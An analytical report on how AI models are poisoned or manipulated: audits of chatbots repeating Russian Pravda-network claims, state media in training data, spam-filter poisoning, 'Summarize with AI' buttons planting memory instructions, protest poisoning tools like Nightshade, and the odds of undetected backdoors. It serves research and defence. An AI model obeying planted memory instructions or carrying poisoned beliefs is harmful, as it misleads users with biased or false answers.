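NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It used three kinds of prompt for each claim. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question. The "leading" prompt was a request for details, worded as if the claim were true. The "malign" prompt was designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation, and sometimes included instructions for getting around its safeguards.

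Based on NewsGuard's percentages, 217 of the 450 answers debunked the claim, 82 gave no useful response and 151, or about 34%, repeated it. One prompt asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, which he had not done. Six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the supposed ban.

The audit had no comparison group of false claims that the Pravda network hadn't spread, so the 34% figure doesn't measure how much the network contributed. Only 56 answers linked to its articles, and some of those debunked the claim, so at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim had no link to Pravda. Some of these came from two chatbots that never cite sources. In other cases the chatbot may have relied on a different site or accepted what the user had said.

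An earlier NewsGuard audit suggests a more general weakness. In July 2024 the company tested ten chatbots on stories that Dougan had planted through fake local news sites, and they repeated the stories 32% of the time. That is almost the same rate as in the later audit, although the earlier one used a different set of Russian falsehoods and took place before much of the network's expansion.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or coding scheme, for using obscure prompts meant to evade safety filters, and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. The last criticism is only partly fair. NewsGuard counted an answer that refuted a claim as a debunk, even if it linked to Pravda. But it counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, and readers can't tell how many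 of the 151 such answers included a warning.

### The data-void explanation

Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on 22 April 2025, using ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used 13 prompts in English. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that major media had already debunked, and five concerned claims so specific that only Pravda sites seemed to cover them. To allow for randomness and location, they entered every prompt four times in each chatbot from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers.

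Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to Pravda sites, but just four of those used the link to support the claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. About a third treated Pravda as one side of a set of "conflicting reports", which gives the site more credit than it deserves.

Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. So Gemini's errors apparently didn't come from Pravda pages it cited.

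The researchers attribute the links to data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage. No newspaper reports on an incident that never happened, so a search for it returns the Pravda article and little else. They argue that successful grooming would produce links for all kinds of prompts, whereas data voids would produce them only for obscure ones. None of the 96 answers to the broad prompts linked to Pravda, compared with 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 of the 160 answers about very specific claims.

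This is good evidence that the chatbots used Pravda when they had few other sources. It is weaker evidence against grooming, because anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids, whether by design or by accident. The researchers accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda's operators do, since the sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. However, operators who copy everything can fill data voids without knowing in advance where they are.

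The test also provides little evidence about training. A model that had learned a claim from Pravda's pages could repeat it without linking to anything, and if the claim was famous, the model would also have learned from many debunkings of it.

The sample is small because the 416 answers came from only 13 prompts about one subject, in one language, on one day. ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok gave nearly the same verdict each time they received the same prompt, so repeating each prompt eight times added little information. The researchers call the study preliminary and say that models of the same brand can behave differently.

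### Why one audit found 34% and the other 5%

Chatbots linked to Pravda at similar rates in the two audits, 12.4% in NewsGuard's and 8.2% in Alyukov and colleagues' (10.6% without their three broad prompts). The audits found different rates of chatbots repeating Pravda's claims.

Including broad prompts can't explain much of this difference. Even if all 21 supporting answers came from the other ten prompts, their rate would be only 6.6%. The wording of the prompts probably matters more. A third of NewsGuard's answers (150) were responses to malign prompts, about as many as it scored as misinformation. The two groups aren't identical, because the Truth Social question was a leading prompt rather than a malign one, and NewsGuard didn't publish a breakdown by type of prompt.

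Differences in scoring also widened the gap between the figures. If a chatbot wrote that Zelensky had reportedly banned the app but that details were unconfirmed, NewsGuard would count the answer as misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues asked only whether an answer confirmed the claim, so they could have counted it as not supporting disinformation.

The audits also averaged results over different sets of chatbots, ten in one and four in the other. Developers had nearly seven weeks between NewsGuard's publication and the second test to block the sites or correct the answers that the press had written about. Nobody has reported how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

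Neither percentage measures how often chatbots mislead ordinary users, because the questions in both audits were mainly or only about known falsehoods. A useful estimate would also require the number of people who ask such questions, which only the chatbot companies know.

### Links in a broader test

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research group, used more general questions in its audit, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025). The audit tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes. Each topic had a neutral question, a biased one and a "malicious" one that demanded material to support a fixed opinion. The audit put every question to each chatbot in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, which produced 300 answers.

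Nearly 18% of the answers cited a source that he attributed to the Russian state, such as RT, Sputnik or a site linked to an intelligence service. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones, and it varied little between languages. He didn't score whether the answers were false, so his 18% figure can't settle the dispute over the 34% and 5% figures. A chatbot can cite RT accurately as evidence of what the Russian government claims, and some of the malicious prompts asked for sources.

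Only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network. This fits the data-void explanation, since newspapers have covered peace talks and refugees thoroughly. But the companies may also have blocked the sites by then. Maristany de las Casas concluded that outsiders have too little data to judge whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

Blocking site addresses does not keep all Russian propaganda out of chatbot answers. ChatGPT answered the same question in three languages by citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. NewsGuard says that Pravda's operators keep registering new domains, and that the original articles would still be online even if every Pravda site disappeared.

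### What a link proves

A link to Pravda in an answer normally means that the chatbot found the page while answering. For example, when NewsGuard asked one chatbot whether Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, the chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March, far too soon for the article to have reached the chatbot through training.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* shows how much retrieval alone can change a model's answers. Researchers asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, varying the articles the models could consult but not their training. Wikipedia articles usually brought the answers closer to Wikipedia's own account. State-media articles moved them further from it in 8 of 16 set-ups and closer in only 2. Articles in English, which governments often write for foreigners, caused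 the largest differences between a model's answers in different languages. The models were already old, the largest being GPT-4o.

None of the three audits separates answers given with web search from answers given without it, so they leave the training question almost untouched.

### Pravda and RT in the training data

DFRLab looked for the network's pages in Common Crawl. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site, and a year later it held about 40,000. Common Crawl releases roughly 2 billion pages at a time, so even if all 40,000 had been in one release, they would have made up about 0.002% of it.

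That is about twice the lowest dose in the brand-preference experiment by Graf and colleagues, although they measured tokens, not pages. But they aimed all of their poison at three pairs of companies, while Pravda's pages cover subjects as different as the war and a plane crash in Washington. The English site alone seems unlikely to shift chatbots' answers towards Moscow in general. An effect seems more plausible on a subject that few others write about.

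DFRLab tried to find out whether any of this text was in a model's training data. It gave the opening sentence of an article to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no post-training, and let the model continue. If the model reproduces the rest word for word, it almost certainly learned the text in training. Most of the Pravda articles are too recent to have been in this model's training data, so the researchers tested older propaganda.

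The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced a Chinese state broadcaster's press release. But it couldn't continue articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Common Crawl didn't capture the text of most pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, because they load it with code that its crawler doesn't run.

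DFRLab concludes that propaganda has "already" compromised training data. The RT result does show that Russian state media was in a major model's training data, but not that the model would present the article's claims as true when answering a question. A pretrained model is supposed to continue the text it is given, even when that text begins with a false claim. DFRLab also cites the 250-document experiment in support of its warning, but that experiment tested whether models could be made to produce gibberish, so it is weak evidence of what a model will tell people about Ukraine.

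Training data contains far more pages from RT and similar outlets than from Pravda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found 8.26 million English-language pages in FineWeb from media outlets that the Russian government controls. The count covers crawls from 2013 to 2025 and can include the same article several times. Still, it is about 200 times the number of Pravda pages that DFRLab found, and these pages had already passed FineWeb's filters. If a model learned a Kremlin claim in training, it probably learned it from the outlets that Pravda copies. Deduplication makes this more likely, because it may remove Pravda's copy of an RT article.

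State media make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English data in each crawl, but the share of that material from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the later rise happened because publicly funded but independent broadcasters started to block crawlers, while controlled outlets mostly didn't. A data void can therefore develop in training data without anyone planting a page. Articles that would have contradicted RT are still on the web, but developers who respect the blocks no longer collect them.

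### Chinese state media as a test of the training route

The strongest evidence that a government's publications can influence a model through training comes from China. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public multilingual training set, for Chinese text that matched news scripted or curated by the state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. An overall percentage can greatly understate how much of a model's training text about politics comes from one government.

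The researchers then gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3–10% of them correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. This suggests that developers' filters let much of the material through, though the evidence is indirect because developers don't publish their training data.

To test the effect, Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model, on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. For example, the original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the retrained model described China as a democratic country. The retraining also shifted answers in other languages, most strongly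 in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* advises caution about this experiment because recently learned documents influence a model more than earlier ones. This matches Souly and colleagues' finding that a planted behaviour faded during further training on clean data. So 6,400 documents is not the number someone would need to scatter through an ordinary training run.

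Finished commercial models showed the same pattern. Nine annotators compared Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the national language favoured the government more where the press was less free. The tested models were out of date by the time the study appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, so the researchers repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found the same pattern.

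The international comparison can't show that state articles caused the difference. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a separate study, notes that Chinese text differs from other text in many ways unrelated to politics, such as being more indirect. Censorship can also change a model's answers by removing criticism, even if the model never learns from a state article. Russian law punishes dissent on some subjects, so even an independent website in Russia may carry only the approved view. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM* had this problem in mind when they filtered Russian text by subject.

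The continued-pretraining experiment avoids these objections because the researchers changed only the text the model learned from. Together, the studies are good evidence that propaganda can shift a model's political answers through training. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded in post-training, but they had to compete with plenty of ordinary text, whereas China's government has spent decades filling Chinese-language media with its own views and keeping other views out.

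Chatbots may repeat Russian propaganda without anyone having deliberately poisoned their training data. Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence models, but they expect governments to try in the future.

A covert network adds less to training data than its volume suggests, because crawlers can already read millions of pages from Russia's open outlets. A network like Pravda could add most in languages with little other text, but it seems to put little effort into its sites in those languages. In the American Sunlight Project's sample, the Guinea-Bissau site published three articles in 48 hours and the Cameroon site published five. The Basque site had no content specific to Basque readers. Operators whose main aim was to influence training data would have good reason to work harder on such sites.

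DFRLab could repeat its completion test once someone releases a large base model trained on crawls from 2025. It would have to use the network's machine translations, because a model that recites a Pravda article in its original language might have learned it from RT. Even a successful test would show only that the model was trained on the text. A developer would have to train a second model without the text and compare the two to find out whether it changed the answers.

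## Recorded attempts by spammers, marketers, protesters and insiders

Researchers can only guess what the Pravda network's operators want from language models. Spammers' motives are clearer, because they earn money when their messages get past a filter, and many filters learn from the mail they process.

### Spammers and mail filters

A Bayesian spam filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then gives the word a score:

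spam score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of good mail with the word)

A score near 1 suggests spam, and a score of 0.5 is not evidence either way. The filter combines the scores of the words in a message and updates them when the user marks a message as spam or legitimate.

In 2004 John Graham-Cumming, a programmer, presented tests of two attacks on POPFile, a filter of this kind. In one, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the other, he sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each with a remote image that revealed whether it had arrived. By training a second filter on the results, he found a few words that would get spam delivered. The method was impractical, and users could defeat it by switching off remote images. People called such attacks "Bayesian poisoning", although Graham-Cumming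 was mainly looking for words that the victim's filter already associated with legitimate mail.

Poisoning in the strict sense changes what the filter learns. If a spammer pads messages with ordinary words and users mark them as spam, those words get higher scores and the filter starts to block legitimate mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. The attacker could also stop a victim from receiving particular messages. In *interesting paper*, a 2008 post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason wrote that he hadn't seen spammers use attacks like these. He had helped write a 2004 study of a similar attack, so he knew what to look for.

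About ten years later, spammers were using a simpler method against Gmail. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them got more spam delivered.

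In an invented example, a simple Bayesian filter is trained on 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones. The word "refinance" appears in 500 of the spam messages and 5 of the legitimate ones, so its spam score is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0005) = 0.99. A spammer then sends 400 new messages containing the word to accounts he controls and reports them all as legitimate. The word is now in 405 of the 10,400 messages labeled legitimate, and its score falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.039) = 0.56. False reports make up only 2% of the training data, but the word now barely indicates spam. Gmail should be harder to fool, because Google combines several classifiers with a reputation system.

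Poisoning suits spammers, who have advantages that someone planting text on the web for a language model lacks. Their reports to a mail filter can enter its training data without passing through a crawl or a quality filter. The operator retrains the mail filter often to keep up with new kinds of spam, so spammers don't wait long for a result. They can measure that result by sending mail to their own accounts, and every extra message delivered may earn them money.

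Frequent retraining also limits the damage. In 2005, Lowd and Meek found that retraining a filter stopped every type of attack they tried, even when the new data contained poison. A spammer therefore has to keep supplying false reports, which may explain why Google saw repeated campaigns. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute. With a limit of one, the 400 reports in the example would take 400 accounts, although accounts are sold on black markets. He also advises operators to compare each new filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and to test it on a fixed set of known attacks and normal content before launch.

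In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from its users. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Tay is a weak precedent for poisoning a language model through the web, because users could make it repeat their words on request, and anything it did learn came directly from their messages.

### Marketers and assistants' memory

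Many companies use "Summarize with AI" buttons like the one in the made-up example that planted a vendor's name in a finance chief's assistant. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to influence assistants' memories, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Each link opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in, typically a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts inserted whole passages of marketing copy.

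All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several of the prompts promoted health or financial sites, where a biased recommendation could do more harm than one for an event planner. Adding a button takes little skill, because free software and website plugins provide the code.

Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether anyone received a different recommendation as a result. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The count probably misses many buttons, because the researchers could see a link only if it appeared in an email. Microsoft also sells tools for detecting such links, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to them.

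There is better evidence that marketers can influence answers through retrieval. Chatbots recommended the nonexistent wristband, and they repeated Germain's hot-dog ranking within a day of his publishing it.

These routes probably reduce the demand for poisoning, since marketers can test a button the same day and change the wording if it fails. Poisoning could reach everyone who uses a model, and users couldn't delete it from a settings page as they can a stored memory. But a company with a few thousand potential customers gains little from that extra reach.

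Marketers could become more interested in poisoning training data if developers closed the easier routes. Microsoft says it blocks known injection patterns and lets users of its Copilot assistant inspect and delete saved memories. Even if every assistant did this, marketers would probably write web pages for search tools to find before they tried to influence training. But crawlers collect those pages too, so a boom in marketing aimed at chatbots could bias future training data without any marketer intending it.

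### Protesters who want models to fail

The founders of Poison Fountain want their text in training data. Futurism reported in January 2026, soon after the launch, that the project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source in the project told The Register, a technology news site, that its members work for major US AI companies. No one has publicly confirmed this in the accounts cited here. If this is true, some members may have inside access to training data, though the service itself feeds faulty code and text to crawlers from outside.

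The project's supporters hope to serve a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. At about four characters per token, that would be 250 billion tokens, 2.5 times as much text as Hu and colleagues used to train each of their main models. But crawlers don't have to request the text or keep it. Zhang and colleagues found only 14 documents from the project's own feed in Common Crawl's releases for January to June 2026. AI companies' crawlers may have collected far more.

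Ten of the 14 documents were code, and all ten passed the public code filter that the researchers tested. But that filter is part of a pipeline for files from code repositories, so somebody would have to upload the code to a site such as GitHub before it could get into training data that way. At least one other protest tool automates the uploading. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on any of this material, so they can't tell whether it would make a model worse at programming.

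The movement also seems small. On Poison Fountain's Reddit forum, the project's developer wrote 53.6% of the posts with known authors and 22.9% of the comments. Claims that the poison works appear in 39.5% of the forum's threads, and doubts appear in 16.3%. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 posts about actions against AI across 25 Reddit communities, and only 151 (4.6%) concerned data poisoning. That figure excludes most posts about Nightshade, which the researchers counted under image protection.

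Some protest tools are meant to waste a crawler's time and money. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a program that feeds scrapers nonsense in the hope of making scraping unprofitable. When Zhang and colleagues crawled their own copy of an iocaine site, each request revealed an average of 4.37 new addresses. They stopped after 1,500 requests with 5,053 addresses still waiting, whereas their crawl of a comparable ordinary site ended after 395 requests. Common Crawl has stored 4,353 distinct documents of iocaine output from two sites run by the program's developer, but little of it is likely to reach a model. Of the pages Zhang and colleagues generated with iocaine, 3.8% passed C4's filters and almost none passed FineWeb's or DCLM's.

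#### Nightshade

Nightshade targets image generators. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Nightshade* as a way to deter developers who scrape artists' work despite requests to opt out. The tool might alter a picture of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, but a model trained on it learns features closer to a cat's. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as a mismatch between a word and its visual counterpart. A model trained on enough of these pictures may draw a cat when a user asks for a dog.

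The attack needs few pictures because, although an image generator may learn from billions, typically only thousands relate to a particular prompt. Shan and colleagues needed fewer than 100 poisoned pictures to control what Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available generator, drew for a chosen prompt. The damage also spread to related concepts, and poisoning a moderate number of unrelated prompts could stop the model from producing usable images of anything.

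People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days, according to a news report that Zhang and colleagues cite. We don't know how many altered pictures those users posted or how many of those pictures developers later trained on. Artists who act separately may weaken one another's efforts, for example if some try to make a model draw cats when asked for dogs and others try to make it draw cars.

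Shan and colleagues measured the effect on models they had poisoned themselves, which doesn't tell us whether altered pictures have damaged a commercial image generator. A developer could also clean the pictures before training. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested such methods on Glaze, a related tool meant to stop models from imitating an artist's style. One method adds noise to a protected picture and then enlarges it with another AI model. A newer version of Glaze resisted imitation no better in a small follow-up test on one artist's work. Nightshade works differently, so these results are only suggestive about it.

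Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit communities that support or debate AI for posts about removing or bypassing the protection on altered images, or about training on those images. They found 31 posts, of which 14 reported a removal tool, removal code or a training test in which the protection failed. So few posts could mean that altered images cause developers little trouble, but professional developers may not discuss the problem on Reddit.

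#### Who gets hurt

TechRadar objects that poisoning puts hospital patients and bank customers at risk and adds to the misinformation and mistakes that AI's critics already complain about. A poisoned medical assistant, for example, might give excellent advice on every condition except one.

SoylentNews' *In the face of rampant AI*, a repost of an article from The Conversation, defends poisoning, arguing that civil disobedience can be justified when lawful practices cause serious injustice. It cites fears for the UK's creative industries, which are worth £124.6 billion and support more than 2.4 million jobs. It also compares poisoning with sabotage in past labour disputes, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. This example partly supports TechRadar's point, because the guests drank the salty tea.

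Artists can reply that developers forced the choice on them by taking work without a licence and ignoring opt-outs. This argument is more convincing from an artist who posts on someone else's platform than from a site owner, who can often block crawlers. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had chosen to block them. The likely harm also matters, since someone who asks for a dog and gets a cat loses a few minutes, while a programmer who relies on faulty code may put other people's data at risk.

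Poison Fountain's founders can't use this reply, because their stated aim is to damage AI whether or not developers pay for their data. They would have to argue that machine intelligence is dangerous enough to justify harming its current users.

### An intern at ByteDance

Fortune (2024) reported in October that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had confirmed firing an intern for having "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models. ByteDance later sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. A claim of this size against an intern is unusual in China, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

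According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleges that the intern, a doctoral student, tampered with a research team's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. It dismissed him in August. ByteDance says he disrupted one research project without affecting official projects or other business. These claims come from a company that is suing him and has reason both to emphasise its losses and to reassure customers about its products.

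The allegation concerns code, so it describes sabotage of training, not data poisoning. An insider with a grievance has little need to poison data if he can disrupt colleagues' work directly and see the result at once. Data poisoning would make more sense for an insider who wanted to leave a hidden behaviour in a released model, because the training run would finish normally and colleagues would be less likely to notice.

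| Who acted | What they stood to gain | Channel | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer groups targeting Gmail | More spam delivered | Live learning from users' reports | At least four large campaigns, with no published result |
| Twitter users targeting Tay | Amusement and attention | Live learning and requests to repeat words | Racist posts, after which Microsoft withdrew the bot |
| 31 companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons | More recommendations | Memory | Varied by assistant, with no published success rate |
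| Marketers promoting a non-existent wristband | Sales or clients' fees | Retrieval | Chatbots recommended it |
| Poison Fountain's founders and supporters | Less capable AI | Training | 14 documents in a public archive, with no test on a model |
| Artists using Nightshade | Less unlicensed scraping | Training | Strong in the researchers' own tests, which didn't cover commercial models |
| ByteDance intern (alleged) | Revenge over resources | Training code | One disrupted research project, according to ByteDance |

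### The missing backdoor

None of these cases involves a released general-purpose model that learned a malicious backdoor from scraped data, and the experiments, audits and news reports described earlier don't document one either. But these sources don't amount to a systematic search, and a confirmed case could be recorded in incident databases, AI laboratories' threat reports or MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems.

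Counting database entries alone would not answer the question. Microsoft links the button campaign to an ATLAS entry called "Memory Poisoning", which involves no training, so a search for "poisoning" would produce false matches. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes the same campaign to more than 50 companies, but Microsoft found about 50 prompts from 31 companies. The entry's AI-generated summary is based on a published article, and a monitor that works this way can list only what someone has already discovered and written about.

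Carlini and colleagues checked training data for purchased domains, and Zhang and colleagues searched it for crawler-trap pages. Both teams knew what kind of source they were looking for, so their methods would miss fluent text from an unknown attacker. Neither team examined the behaviour of released models.

#### Few attacks, or attacks nobody noticed

Suppose attackers have successfully poisoned *k* models, and each attack has a probability *d* that somebody detects it and reports it publicly. If the cases are independent:

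P(no public case) = (1 − d)^k

If each successful attack had a 50% chance of being detected and disclosed, the chance that ten attacks would produce no public case would be about one in a thousand. If each had a 5% chance, it would be 60%. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence against many conspicuous attacks, but weak evidence against a few well-hidden ones.

The value of *d* depends on what the attacker planted. A model that writes broken code for everyone would probably fail its developer's tests, but the developer might fix it without telling anyone. Users can see a bias towards one brand, but an investigator would struggle to prove that planted text caused it. A backdoor can stay hidden through ordinary tests until someone uses the trigger. Companies also have little commercial reason to announce that somebody corrupted their training data.

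But most attackers eventually have to use a backdoor to profit from it, and each use may leave evidence, such as a log or a stolen password. An intelligence service could wait for years or use the backdoor only once, so the lack of confirmed cases is much weaker evidence against backdoors planted by spies than against those planted by criminals.

Many attempts may also have failed without anyone noticing, so we can't infer from the recorded successes how many people have tried. Poison Fountain's operators are certainly trying, and Dougan told an audience in Moscow that he hoped to change AI worldwide. If curation discards most planted text and training weakens the effect of the rest, there could be thousands of attempts and no poisoned model to discover.

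The history of spam suggests that attackers can take years to follow researchers. Four years after his study, Mason still hadn't seen spammers using the published attacks, but by late 2017 Google was recording large campaigns that used a simpler method. Spammers may have started earlier without anyone reporting it. They could also send false reports straight to the filter and soon check the result. People who plant text on the web can't do this, so there is less reason to expect a similar wave of attacks on language models.

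The lack of criminal cases probably means that attacks are rare, because repeatedly using poisoning for profit would be hard to hide. It is very weak evidence about whether there are backdoors that nobody has triggered.

Investigators could also misdiagnose a poisoned model. If a coding agent runs a malicious command, they may reasonably suspect prompt injection and look for a hostile web page or document. If they find none, they could run the same offline test as for the wristband, on a clean machine with the same file names. If the agent produces the command again, the developer could search the training data for the address in the command.

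## How practitioners and official bodies rank the threat

Surveys since 2020 suggest that people who build AI systems worry about poisoning when somebody describes it to them, but rarely prepare for it.

### More feared than experienced

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. According to a later review by Apruzzese and colleagues, most participants didn't know how to respond to such attacks and worried mainly about poisoning.

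In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues put similar questions to 139 practitioners. They first asked about the most pressing security challenges, without naming any attack. Only seven answers mentioned poisoning, while 35 concerned ordinary security problems such as access control. The researchers then described several attacks in two sentences each and asked how relevant each one was. This time poisoning caused the most concern, as it had in 2020.

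Twenty-four participants (17.3%) said that somebody had circumvented their AI systems, but many of their descriptions were too vague to classify or concerned data breaches and other ordinary attacks. Only two described poisoning. One wrote only that systems had been retrained to give false outputs. The other reported that a partner company's employees, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. They already had access to the data, so they didn't need a crawler to collect poisoned material.

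Another participant described a malware detector that got worse because one family of malware dominated its training data. A badly configured filter had caused the imbalance, but the participant said it looked "kind of like a poisoning attack".

About half of the 139 participants thought an attack on their AI systems in the next year was unlikely, and 17.2% thought it was likely. Those who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data (14 answers) or that it didn't apply to their product (9). Eight doubted that any attacker would bother. These reasons make sense for a hospital that trains a model on its own clinical studies, but not for a company that trains on web pages.

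Participants who said they already knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them and had more defences in place. Knowing about the attacks could have made them more concerned, or they could have learned about the attacks because they were already concerned.

### Few defences and no monitoring

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers to find out why firms so rarely deploy defences against attacks on machine learning. They recruited on a freelancing site without mentioning security, so they didn't attract only people already interested in it. Nearly half of the interviewees had never heard of such attacks. Only one had put a defence in place, and none monitored their models for attacks.

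Participants mostly learned what a project, a client or a compliance course required, and those requirements almost never covered attacks on models. Their employers' security training dealt with passwords and phishing. One participant had taken security courses to satisfy big clients, but the researchers knew of no commercial certificate on machine-learning attacks that a client could have requested. Only one participant, a defence contractor, had assigned work that included such attacks, and that participant's team still had to persuade data suppliers that the danger was real.

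Responsibility was also unclear. The people who built models worked separately from those in charge of security, and one participant considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". People who wanted to learn more found academic papers hard to follow and even harder to apply, while podcasts and blogs described attacks without explaining what to do about them.

Mink and colleagues consider the threat real. They cite attackers who poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, so that it classified harmless files as malware. Their interviews can't show how common such attacks are. Many of the practitioners they interviewed had never weighed poisoning against other threats because nobody had told them about it, so a firm's inaction is weak evidence of how it views the risk.

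### Less access than researchers assumed

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, who also ran the 139-person survey, tested whether researchers were studying attackers with unrealistic powers. They asked 271 practitioners about who had access to their data and models. In the survey, 71.6% said that third parties couldn't access their training data, and 6.6% said it was public. Only 4.7% let outsiders access both the training data and the finished model's inputs. An attacker usually needs both to plant a backdoor and then trigger it.

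The researchers compared these answers with a review of 16 poisoning papers. The attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data in 13 of the papers, and more than 30% in the other three. At most about 11% of the practitioners got between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources, where an outsider could most easily tamper with it. Most used either no public data or a great deal.

This was a fair criticism of the older papers, but it applies much less to recent pretraining experiments, in which poison made up 0.1% of the data or far less.

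A private dataset can also contain material written by strangers. Among practitioners whose training data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources. Of all participants, 48.1% fine-tuned models made by someone else. An attacker who poisoned one of those models would not need access to the firm's data.

Grosse and colleagues left out people who only used products such as ChatGPT, so their results give little evidence about firms that buy a finished model. They also asked how detectable attacks are, on a scale of up to 100, but couldn't use the answers because they clustered around 50 in a pattern that suggested guessing.

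### Has one organisation in four been poisoned?

A 2025 survey produced a much more alarming figure. In it, 26% of security managers in Britain and the United States said they worked for organisations that had been victims of data poisoning, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025). Censuswide ran the survey for IO, formerly ISMS.online, which sells a platform for managing information security. BetaNews' *One in four organizations victims of AI data poisoning* puts the sample at more than 3,000 people, so about 780 must have said yes.

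In the 2022 survey, two of 139 people (1.4%) described a case. Differences in timing and respondents seem unlikely to explain the 18-fold gap between the two surveys, although attacks could have become more common in three years. Security managers also answered for a whole organisation, and they may hear about incidents that a data scientist never does.

A more likely explanation is that managers understood "poisoning" loosely. They may have counted a manipulated web page, a tampered assistant memory or a dataset that somebody spoiled by accident. The comparison with deepfakes supports this explanation, as only 20% of the organisations reported a deepfake or cloning incident in the previous year. An employee can notice a faked video call, but proving that someone poisoned a model requires access to its training data and a lot of forensic work. Organisations would therefore probably report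 strictly defined poisoning less often than deepfakes, even if it happened as often.

Survey respondents may also report concern about a threat because it sounds plausible. In the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it less relevant on average than the real attacks, but some were highly concerned about it.

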